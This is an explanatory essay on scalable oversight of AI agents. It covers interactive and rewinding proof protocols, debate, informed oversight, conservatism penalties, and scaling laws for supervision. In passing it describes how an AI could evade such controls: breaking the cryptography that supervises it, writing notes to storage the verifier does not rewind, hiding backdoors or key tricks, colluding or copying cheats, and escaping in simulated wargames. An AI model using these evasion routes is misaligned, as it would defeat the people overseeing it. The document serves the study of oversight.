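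People disagree about what counts as solving the prize problem on Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI's model produced a proof that the theory exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists confirmed that the formal statement matched the problem, though they said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit replied in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the theorem establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. The million lines of Lean code may be flawless whichever side is right, so someone has to read the description and decide what it requires.

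The engineer with the software agent could use proofs too. The Lean presentation describes an AI system that rewrote zlib, a compression library, in Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data returns the original. Tests can't establish this because they cover only some inputs, and a table of memorised answers would not satisfy the theorem. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so a compressor and decompressor that both left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

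### Proof by questioning

A verifier can sometimes check a claim by asking questions, even without a written proof. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a prover claims that they have different colours. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and will be right half the time. The chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers she has very good evidence that the colours differ, even though she still can't see the difference.

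This is an interactive proof, which has two defining properties. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. *Soundness* means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with some small probability. Soundness is valuable for oversight because it can hold against a prover of unlimited intelligence. In the example, it comes from the coin tosses, which a more intelligent prover is no better at guessing.

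Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of problems that have an interactive proof with a fast verifier, and PSPACE is the set that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Solving a PSPACE problem may still take an astronomical amount of time, so a fast verifier can check the outcome of a computation that it could never finish. Working out whether the first player can force a win in a board game is often a PSPACE problem.

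The theorem assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes in its checks, but people sometimes do. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for such mistakes. In its protocol, a person puts a series of small checks to a language model, rejects the claim as soon as one fails and accepts it after enough have passed. More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake. If she performs each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim passes 20 checks only about 67% of the time.

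Small checks are also easier to get right. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person verifying the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Under the mental loads they assumed but did not measure in people, five small random checks meet the error targets, while doing the whole multiplication with the same total effort does not.

### Debate between two provers

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using two AI systems as provers. The systems defend opposing answers, and a much weaker judge decides between them.

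Suppose one debater says a million-step calculation gives 7 and the other says it gives 9. The judge asks both for the result after step 500,000. If their answers differ, they diverged in the first half, and if their answers match, they diverge in the second. The judge then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. After about 20 questions, the debaters disagree about a single step, which the judge can work out herself. A debater who has been truthful throughout wins.

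Irving and his co-authors proved that DEBATE = PSPACE, meaning that debates with a fast judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. The board game illustrates why. To settle whether the first player can force a win, each debater plays one side as well as possible, and the judge only has to recognise who has won.

Interactive proofs with one prover can handle the same class of problems as debate without relying on anyone's honesty, whereas debate relies on it heavily. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists three assumptions behind debate: the two systems have the right incentives, they are equally capable, and one of them is truthful. If both debaters say 9 when the answer is 7, the judge has no disagreement to pursue. The original debate proposal acknowledges that truthfulness depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

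Lying may sometimes be easier than exposing a lie. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. Suppose the argument has a thousand plausible steps and one of them is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step to attack. She could recompute any step in the million-step calculation, but in a chain of plausible claims there may be nothing to recompute. If she picks a step at random, she has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and the judge will probably conclude that her objection is baseless. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens with real debaters and judges.

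### When part of the computation is a human judgement

Shamir's theorem needs no truthful debater, but his method works on calculations with exact rules. People still study debate because the tasks they want to oversee often include steps without such rules, such as deciding whether a clause in a contract is fair. Theorists represent such a judgement as an oracle, which answers the verifier's questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. An external database can also be an oracle.

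Shamir's proof depends on being able to inspect the calculation, because the method rewrites it in terms of polynomials, expressions such as x³ + 2x. Two different polynomials of degree d, where d is the highest power of x, are equal at no more than d points. If the prover offers a false polynomial of degree one million and the verifier compares it with the true one at a random point out of 2^64, the chance that the two agree is less than one in ten trillion. A single false step in the calculation therefore affects almost every point, so a verifier that checks one random point will almost certainly detect it.

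Chen and colleagues show that if the oracle is a polynomial of fairly low degree, the verifier needs to ask it only one question. A database can be converted into this form, but a person can't. Nobody has a polynomial for a lawyer's opinion, and even if someone constructed one from her answers about real contracts, the verifier would have to ask her about random points that correspond to no contract.

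A result *relativises* if it still holds when both sides can consult any oracle. DEBATE = PSPACE relativises, because when a debate narrows to a single step, that step can be a question for the human. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise. AISI's alignment team considers relativising essential for any interactive proof meant to help with AI safety.

As Chen and colleagues explain, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no efficient protocol with a single prover can relativise for every computation. This means that no such protocol can check every computation that consults an outside source of answers, such as a person's judgement. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve each of its 10,000 clauses. One bad clause makes the contract unacceptable, and the verifier cannot detect it from the lawyer's approval of the other 9,999, so the verifier would have to ask the lawyer about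 nearly all of them.

### Why 300 questions can be enough

Chen and colleagues avoid this barrier by considering only *robust* computations. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. Suppose a company wants to know whether most of its 100,000 complaints are about billing, and 60,000 are. A prover would have to misreport at least 10,000 complaints to reverse the result, so the computation is robust to changes in fewer than 10% of the answers. If only 50,001 complaints were about billing, a single false answer could reverse it.

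Now suppose that a computation is 1% robust and the prover claims a false result. More than 1% of the answers behind it must be false. A random answer is therefore true with a probability below 0.99, and the probability that 300 random answers are all true is below

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049.

With 300 questions, the verifier misses the deception less than 5% of the time, whether the computation used 100,000 judgements or 100 million. For other values of ε, about 3/ε questions give the same protection.

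The engineer's random audits were weak against an agent that cheats only rarely. Assuming robustness removes this weakness, because false answers too rare to detect are also too rare to change the result. Chen and colleagues argue that this assumption is natural for human judgement, because people make mistakes anyway and a result that depends on every answer isn't worth much. They suggest adding redundancy where necessary, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

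This is convincing for the complaints but not for the contract. If three lawyers assess each clause, there are 30,000 answers, and a prover who wants to hide one bad clause has to falsify only two of them. Redundancy protects against a lawyer's occasional error but not against a prover who chooses where to lie. The same is true of software, where one malicious line can matter more than all the others. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

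Even for a robust computation, the verifier has to stop the prover from choosing its answers after learning which ones the verifier will check. Their most efficient protocol for robust computations works as follows.

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question for the oracle along with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list, which it computes with a cryptographic hash function. If the prover later changed an entry, the list would no longer match the fingerprint.
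3. It proves, using an existing cryptographic method, that it has a list with this fingerprint and that the answers on the list lead to the claimed result. The verifier does not read the list.
4. The verifier picks entries at random, and the prover reveals them. The verifier puts the same questions to the real oracle.
5. The verifier accepts the result if all the answers match.

After step 3, the prover can support a false result only with false answers. Robustness guarantees many of them, so the random sample will probably include one. However, a prover that could break the hash function could avoid detection by changing the list after seeing the sample. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that need no cryptography, but the verifier's work then grows with the size and depth of the computation.

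### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with control over the prover's memory. Whoever controls the computer an AI model runs on can save the model's state and restore it later, which erases the model's record of everything since the save. They can therefore question the model many times, and it will have no record of the earlier questioning.

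In simplified form, the protocol has four steps.

1. The prover carries out the computation and prepares a long encoded record of it, including the oracle's answers, but does not send the record.
2. The verifier saves the prover's state.
3. The verifier asks for one symbol of the record, restores the saved state, asks for another symbol, and so on.
4. The verifier uses these symbols to check the calculation and to recover a random sample of the questions and answers. It then puts the sampled questions to the real oracle.

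Rewinding stops the prover from adjusting its second reply in light of the first question. Each reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question, so the replies are as fixed as if the prover had written the whole record down. The verifier can read so little of the record because it is encoded with an error-correcting code. The encoded records of any two different computations differ in many places, so a prover can't hide a false step by changing one or two symbols.

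A single run accepts a false result at most one time in three. The chance that 26 runs, each from the same starting state, all accept it is below one in a trillion. These bounds hold even for a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier must read the description of the computation once, but can then reuse what it has prepared. Its work on each new input depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on the robustness, and hardly at all on the length of the computation.

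Guan and colleagues avoid cryptography because it rests on assumptions that certain problems are hard. They point to AI-discovered results from October 2026, still under review, that would refute one well-known assumption of this type, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If those results hold, they also lead to a faster attack on a widely used kind of encryption, so an AI system might learn to break the cryptography used to supervise it.

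The prover also ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast when the researchers adapted an existing cryptographic proof system to use rewinding. One reason is that a prover gets only one attempt when the verifier is watching. A prover working alone can retry in private until a false proof passes by chance, so a cryptographic system has to make that extremely improbable.

All of this fails if the prover has storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. An agent that could leave a note in an outside file would know what the verifier had already asked. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems show that people can't assume an AI system is isolated.

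### About 76 questions instead of 67 million

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on pictures of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small image classifier, modelled on the judge in Irving and his co-authors' original debate experiment. It was given only six pixels of a picture and classified whether they looked like a particular digit. The computation queried the oracle on many random sets of six pixels and returned the majority answer. The researchers increased the number of queries from 256 (2^8) to about 67 million (2^26), and set the protocol to accept a false result less than once in a trillion times.

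| Judgements in the computation | Oracle questions the verifier asked | Verifier's time relative to direct computation | Prover's time relative to direct computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times | 117 times |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The verifier asked a median of about 76 questions at almost every computation size. The number stayed about the same because these computations had a robustness of about 0.31. If at least 31% of the answers behind a false result are false, the chance that 76 randomly chosen answers are all true is 0.69^76, or about one in two trillion.

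The protocol saved time only on computations that needed more than about seven million judgements. For small computations, the verifier would have been thousands of times faster doing the work itself. But the test was unfavourable to the protocol because the researchers had stored the oracle's answers in advance, so each one took less than a billionth of a second to look up. If a person took one second per judgement, 67 million judgements would take more than two years and 80 would take less than a minute and a half.

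The researchers acknowledge that this was only a proof of concept. They selected pictures for which the computation was robust. The result was a simple majority, so the verifier could have estimated it without a prover by sampling about as many judgements itself. The protocol is meant for computations that do more with the answers, such as using some of them to decide what to ask next. The researchers also did not count the work of saving and restoring the prover, though each restoration of a large model means copying a lot of data.

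The prover in the experiment had the oracle's answer to every question. If the oracle were a person, the prover would have to predict most of her answers, because the point is to avoid asking her. An honest prover whose predictions were right 99% of the time would pass all 76 checks only 47% of the time. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, because the result would still hold with many more, but it would then need a larger sample to keep the same protection.

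### What the verifier needs

A verifier in the rewinding protocol needs four things.

- *Randomness that the prover can't predict.* Choosing 80 entries out of 67 million takes about 2,000 random bits. If the prover could guess the choices in advance, it would have to be truthful only about those 80.
- *A specification.* The verifier must have an exact description of the computation whose result the prover claims to know.
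- *Some trusted judgements.* The protocol treats the oracle's answers as correct by definition. If a persuasive but unfair clause would fool the lawyer, the protocol will approve it too.
- *Control of the prover's memory.* Chen and colleagues use a hash function for the same purpose, and debate uses a truthful opponent.

A proof checker manages with only a specification and a complete proof.

None of these verifiers has to be able to do the prover's task or know how the prover works inside. The verifier in the rewinding protocol also doesn't have to assume any limit on the prover's intelligence. A fairly simple program can do all of the verifier's work except supply the trusted judgements. Those may well require understanding, so the protocols reduce how often somebody has to exercise it but don't remove the need for it entirely.

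### Tasks that nobody can describe

All of these methods start from an exact description of the task. In the protocols of Chen and colleagues, the verifier has a description of the computation but is too weak to perform it. They list the case where the verifier has no such description as an open problem, and note that this would include training an AI system to do something that people don't know how to do themselves.

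Many tasks can be described in part. The engineer can require a fast database query to return the same rows as a slow, simple one, and the agent can then prove that it does. She may also want error messages that make sense to an annoyed customer, which she can't define exactly but could check by asking customers about a random sample of the messages. She first has to realise, though, that error messages matter. If she forgets to ask whether the program keeps customers' data private, an agent can satisfy every requirement on her list with a program that publishes that data.

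## Whether supervising a general intelligence takes general intelligence

If nobody can write down exactly what an agent should do, a proof checker has nothing to check against. A supervisor with its own judgement is then a natural alternative, and some people conclude that only a general intelligence can supervise another. Their argument has three premises.

1. To judge an action, a supervisor must know what the agent knew when it chose that action.
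2. A general agent may draw on anything, so its supervisor must be able to represent everything the agent might do.
3. A system that can represent all of that is itself a general intelligence.

If all three are true, the supervisor is as hard to trust as the agent, and needs a supervisor of its own.

### The copied picture

In 2016 the computer scientist Paul Christiano described the difficulty behind the first premise, which became known as the informed oversight problem. Suppose someone asks an agent for an original picture, and the agent copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent needed only one picture to do this, but a supervisor who wants to rule out copying must compare the result with every picture the agent might have seen. At one picture per second, checking a billion pictures would take nearly 32 years. Even a supervisor much more intelligent than the agent has this problem,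 because she doesn't know which picture the agent used.

The software agent could cause similar trouble with an encryption key. It should choose the key at random, but it might instead compute the key from a secret phrase with a hash function, so that anyone who knows the phrase can read the data. The key looks random either way, so the engineer can't detect the trick from the key unless she guesses the phrase, but she would see it at once in a log of the agent's commands.

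Logs don't always help, because an agent that memorised a picture during training can reproduce it without opening any file. Christiano suggested training agents to explain their choices, for example by pointing out similar pictures in their training data. But he noted that an honest explanation will sometimes lower the agent's score.

In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders suggests making up for rare detection with a large penalty. If copying gains the agent 1 point and the supervisor catches it once in 1,000 times, a penalty of more than 1,000 points means that copying loses points on average. The supervisor could then check a small random sample of pictures. But Saunders assumes that the supervisor knows a set of checks that always includes one that would expose the copy, and that the agent correctly takes the penalty into account. An agent that learns by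 trial and error might never receive such a rare penalty in training.

The first premise is therefore true for some aims, such as originality, that depend on how the agent arrived at its result. It is false for others, such as lossless compression, where a library either returns the original file or doesn't, whatever its author knew. Even where the premise is true, it is about the supervisor's information. Christiano's example shows that a more intelligent supervisor may still fail, but it is not evidence that a less intelligent supervisor with the right information would fail.

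### From information to generality

Gumbau Mezquita argues for the other two premises. He starts with a checker that inspects an agent's behaviour on a limited set of inputs. If someone changes a safe agent so that it behaves unsafely on one input outside that set, the checker will still approve it. He argues that a supervisor must be able to represent the agent's entire behaviour to avoid such blind spots. Since the agent can carry out any computation, the supervisor must be able to as well, which makes it a general AI by his definition.

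The regress follows from a theorem that no algorithm can tell, for every system that rewrites itself, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after its next rewrite. If the supervisor also rewrites itself, nobody can guarantee that it will remain a good supervisor. Adding another supervisor above it only moves the problem up a level, so the top supervisor is always uncertified, however many there are.

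Even a simple system can be Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation. Ordinary programming languages are, and so is a simulator of a few dozen lines, given enough memory. Such a simulator can represent anything a general AI computes, in the sense that it can run the same program, but on its own it can't write an essay or plan a holiday. Premise 3 is therefore false if "general intelligence" means competence across a wide range of tasks.

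The regress also depends on every supervisor rewriting itself. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor must be Turing-complete, but a Turing-complete program doesn't have to change its own code. The kernel of a proof checker stays the same until people replace it. He accepts that a fixed system in a fixed, finite setting can in principle be verified, so a tower of supervisors could end with a small, unchanging program that people have examined carefully.

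### Rice's theorem

These arguments draw on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. It concerns what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. For example, it covers whether a program ever deletes the customer database, but not whether its code contains the word "delete", which a simple text search can check. Rice proved that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can tell correctly, for every program, whether that program has it.

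To see why, suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any given program would delete a database. Take any program X that doesn't touch the database, and add a final line that deletes it. The combined program deletes the database if and only if X finishes, so the checker's verdict would reveal whether X finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can work this out for every program.

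For example, X might try one set of whole numbers after another until it finds a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. The combined program is safe only because the theorem is true. To approve it correctly in 1900, a checker would have needed to prove the theorem, which mathematicians didn't do until the 1990s.

Rice's theorem applies to all algorithms. An AI supervisor runs an algorithm, however intelligent it is, so it can't be right about every program. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer an intelligent supervisor to a simple one.

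### Approving only what comes with a proof

A supervisor doesn't have to be right about every program. It can approve only programs that come with a valid proof of safety. If its proof checker is sound and the definition of safety is right, it never approves an unsafe program, though it will refuse some safe ones. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) makes a similar point about whole AI systems. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what people intend, but people may still be able to build particular systems that are provably aligned.

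Because a proof covers every input, this supervisor also avoids the blind spots of a checker that only looks at outputs. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this approach separately under its usual name, proof-carrying code, and objects mainly to the resources it requires.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) shows that a supervisor who approves only programs proven safe under a finite set of rules must reject some safe ones. If the rules provided a proof for every safe program and for no unsafe one, anyone could run two searches side by side. One would go through all possible proofs, and the other would run the program on more and more inputs, for longer each time, to check for a deletion. One of the searches would eventually succeed, which would settle whether the program was safe. Rice's theorem rules out any such method, so some safe programs must lack a proof under those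 rules. Adding rules can let some of these programs through, but never all of them.

This loss is probably small, because engineers rarely need a program whose safety depends on a deep theorem. They can usually ask for a version that is easier to prove safe, such as one without permission to delete anything. A more common problem is that a proof exists but takes too long to find. If an agent can fix a security hole in an hour but needs a week to prove the fix safe, a supervisor that refuses the fix until it sees the proof leaves customers exposed for a week.

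*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* recommends building AI systems that always halt, as a program with a time limit does. One can then, in principle, work out whether the system has a given property, though this doesn't make the system aligned. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a finite problem can still be too large to solve in practice. Chess has about 10^44 positions by his count, and a computer that examined a trillion of them every second would need about 3 × 10^24 years.

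Agents that rewrite themselves add a further delay. A proof covers only the version it was written for, so the supervisor has to keep each new version from running until that version has its own proof.

### Looking only for harm

A supervisor that refuses every unproved action would rule out most of what people want from agents, because most of it has no exact specification. A less strict supervisor allows actions it doesn't understand as long as it can recognise harm, just as a smoke alarm protects a kitchen without any information about the recipe.

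Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, built a system on this principle. At each step, the agent has several possible actions, each with a score U for how well it serves the agent's own objective. One option is always a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Several weaker programs, the overseers, also score every action, for example on safety or on whether it stays within the task. An action's penalty, Δ, is the total amount by which the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the default. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

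U − λΔ,

where λ sets the level of caution.

Suppose that installing a patch has a U of 10 and doing nothing has a U of 4. One overseer scores the two options 1 point apart and another scores them 2 points apart, so Δ is 3. If λ is 1, the patch's total is 10 − 3 = 7, which is more than 4, so the system installs it. If λ is 3, the total is only 10 − 9 = 1, so the system does nothing.

The system adjusts λ after every action. If the user accepts harm in 5% of cases, λ rises by 0.95 of a fixed step after a harmful action and falls by 0.05 of a step after a harmless one, so it takes nineteen harmless actions to reverse the rise from one harmful action. If harm happens more often than once in 20 actions, λ keeps rising until the system falls back on the default. Overman and Bayati prove that, given a safe enough default, the long-run rate of harm stays at or below the rate the user accepts, even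 if an adversary chooses the situations.

They tested this on coding tasks with a stronger agent they had deliberately misaligned, and on text-based games that record ethical violations. In both, the violation rate came close to the target, and no overseer had to understand the agent's full abilities or goals.

The formula requires at least one overseer to score a harmful action differently from the default. Otherwise Δ is zero and no value of λ will stop the action. Adjusting λ also depends on someone discovering the harm, so a back door that stays hidden for a year counts as harmless during that time. Christiano's problem therefore remains whenever harm leaves no trace the supervisor can recognise. Stolen passwords, for example, can leave a network in encrypted traffic that looks like any other.

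The method has drawbacks even when detection works. The penalty counts differences in both directions, so it also discourages actions that the overseers consider much better than doing nothing. A 5% rate of harm is also too high when the harm is erased databases, though it may be acceptable for untidy code.

### Dividing the work

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether there has to be a single general agent to supervise. He describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing a limited task. Together they could do everything people expect of a general intelligence, including developing new services. Even a demanding job such as engineering design breaks down into subtasks that don't require an agent with wide-ranging goals. The services can also compete with and check one another, and some can help people criticise and monitor the rest.

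For the software company, one system might turn the engineer's request into a specification, another write the code, another look for inputs that break it, and another compare its behaviour with the specification. The engineer would make the final decision. None of the checking systems would need every ability the job takes. For example, the one that looks for bad inputs could be very good at finding them but unable to write a usable program.

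The objection that this collection is itself a general intelligence is partly right, because the checkers together have to cover whatever might go wrong. But no single system has to combine all their abilities and pursue goals of its own, so there need not be a regress of ever more general supervisors.

A fault may still fall outside every role, as when features work separately but fail together. The systems might also collude. Drexler argues that collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt, even among superintelligent systems. But the agents in Vaid's experiments copied one another's cheats without having to agree, and preventing collusion wouldn't stop that. Drexler thinks his approach reduces the problem of controlling general AI but doesn't solve it.

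### When supervisor and agent make the same mistakes

The cheapest way to fill these roles is to run one language model several times with different instructions, but the writer and the reviewer may then make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of an agent's programs have a serious fault. If the reviewer misses 10% of the faulty programs, 1% of all the agent's programs will be faulty and still pass review. If it misses 60% because it shares the misunderstandings that caused many of the faults, that figure rises to 6%. The same reviewer might still do very well when tested on other people's code.

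Good evidence suggests that language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

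*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend, and found that models acting as judges favoured models that resembled them. This is a problem for the view that a supervisor should match the agent's intelligence. A more capable supervisor is better at judging code in general, but its mistakes may overlap more with those of a capable agent. A weaker reviewer that misses 30% of faults, regardless of which agent made them, would catch more of this agent's faults than a stronger reviewer that misses 60% of this agent's faults.

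People share errors too. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Every version passed more than 99% of a million tests. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the tests, far more than independent errors would explain. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and different people get those same parts wrong.

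A supervisor is less likely to repeat the mistakes of the system it supervises if it uses different information or a different method. Comparing the results of a fast database query with those of a slow, simple one takes very little intelligence, but it catches mistakes that a similar model might repeat if it reviewed the fast query.

### Strong models with weak teachers

Differences in knowledge also matter when a weak model trains a strong one. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, including its mistakes. GPT-4 became more accurate than its teacher, which it could not have done by imitation alone. The researchers called this weak-to-strong generalisation. With an adjustment that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks.

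The researchers measured how much of the gap between teacher and student the training recovered. If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 90% after training on correct answers, a student that scores 75% after training on the teacher's answers has recovered half of the gap. Students recovered much less of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

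GPT-4 already had most of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, so the weak labels probably served mainly to show it which task to perform. This suggests that the method should fail when the labels contain consistent mistakes, which the student would learn as part of the task. Scattered mistakes give it no pattern to learn. Later work supports this explanation. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) derived mathematical conditions under which a student can correct its teacher's errors, and Goel and colleagues found that much of the improvement comes from knowledge that the teacher and student don't share.

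Both original models are now long out of date. The experiment also gives little evidence about whether a weak supervisor can check a strong system. GPT-4 was not trying to mislead its teacher, and Burns and colleagues could measure the recovered gap only because they had the correct answers, which a supervisor of a superhuman system wouldn't have.

### How success depends on the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied supervision against an opponent that is trying to escape it. They had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, supervised and the other, the Houdini, tried to get past it. Each model received a separate rating for each role on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

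1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard wins 50% of its games against an opponent with the same rating and about 9% against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different models.

| Game | What the Guard does | Who gains from more general ability | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
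| Mafia | Works out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Both, but Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | Guards | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spots a hidden fault in a program | Both, but Houdinis more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stops an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guards | 9.4% |

The last column covers nested oversight. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of a still stronger one. Smaller capability gaps are easier to manage, but every step has to succeed.

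Suppose the final system is 800 points above the trusted model in general ability, each of these points is worth one point in the game, and the game favours the Guard by 400 points when both sides are equally able. With a single step, the Guard is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 400 points, each succeeds 50% of the time and both succeed 25% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and all four succeed 33% of the time. With more steps than that, the overall chance falls because the additional chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. If the game favoured neither side, nesting would reduce the chance of success from 1% with a single step to 0.8% with two.

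The figures in the table assume the best number of steps for each game. Even debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance, since the judge chooses between two answers. The predicted success rates are lower for larger gaps.

Engels and colleagues derived these forecasts from lines fitted to single games, without running any nested oversight. They multiplied the chances of success at each step as if the steps were independent, but one mistake may make the next more likely. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards, so the 10% forecast relies heavily on extrapolation. The models are also old now, and they were role-playing an escape, which is very different from attempting one.

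The detailed results of Backdoor Code are more encouraging than its forecast. More capable Houdinis won more often mainly because they more often produced a back door that worked and still passed the program's tests. Among back doors that met both conditions, those from more capable Houdinis were no more likely to fool the Guard.

In some games, extra intelligence also stops helping beyond a certain level. To test their method, Engels and colleagues used a game in which two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then always brings the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21 cannot lose, so a two-line program that goes first will beat an opponent of any intelligence. The researchers recommend looking for forms of oversight in which the Guard starts with an advantage and the Houdini gains little from being smarter. Interactive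 proofs are an extreme example.

### People judging a model's answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested human supervisors who knew less about the questions than the language model they were supervising. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language based on formal logic. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first answered on their own, then questioned the model and could change their answer. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on three of each person's four questions.

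The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still below the model's own 75%, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. In the 192 cases where the model's initial answer was wrong, they reached the right answer 72 times. But an overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had got right.

Even the 72 successes were not all good supervision. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from several questions. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

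Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This helped them when the model was wrong, but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and had much more time, about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw the model's answer and reasoning, and half also received a list of points to research, written by the same model. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

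An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) seemed more promising, because people working with a model did better than the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that on factual questions, longer conversations were associated with worse results. They suspect people did well partly by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This works only when people know things the model doesn't, which is much less often the case with today's models than with those of 2022.

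### Ability, expertise and access

General reasoning ability made little difference to accuracy in Recchia and colleagues' first study. Numeracy had a correlation of 0.25 with accuracy, so it accounted for only about 6% of the variation between people. Logical reasoning with syllogisms had a correlation of 0.15, and scores on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers had no clear relation to accuracy. General ability also barely improved the Guards' performance in Backdoor Code, although it helped them in the other three games.

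Knowledge of the particular field seems to matter more than general intelligence. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. The combination usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The people in the second group of experiments were presumably no less intelligent, but they were less able to tell when to overrule the AI.

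Access to information can make up for a supervisor's limited ability. Khan and colleagues (2024) had two language models debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the system marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without any help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. The debates gave the judges relevant passages and arguments about what the passages meant, without making the judges more intelligent. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on tasks where the judge already had the same information as the debaters, and found no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

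An engineer who can't keep up with her agent should therefore probably start by getting its logs and the documents it used, and then find a reviewer who knows the field. A more intelligent general-purpose reviewer is the right choice mainly when she can't tell in advance which field problems will arise in, as will happen with a general agent that may repair a database and then draft a contract.

A team of specialists could supervise both jobs, but someone would have to notice when a task fell outside everyone's expertise, and then refuse it or find help. That takes some breadth, though far less than doing the tasks would. It also takes an accurate sense of one's own limits, which the freelancers lacked when 20 minutes of research made them more confident in wrong answers.

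## Which capabilities oversight needs, and how far people and machines have them

A supervisor who knows the field and has the logs can still fail. She may be unable to stop the agent, too tired to read the logs, or indifferent to what happens. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and colleagues address these failures with four conditions for effective oversight. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risks, and ask what a person needs in order to reduce them.

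- *Causal power*: she can establish a sufficient causal connection to the part of the world that matters. A broken stop button gives her none.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about her situation to recognise the risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on any of the actions open to her and then carry it out. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
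- *Fitting intentions*: she wants what her role requires, which here means reducing risks while giving other interests their due weight. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software could meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm.

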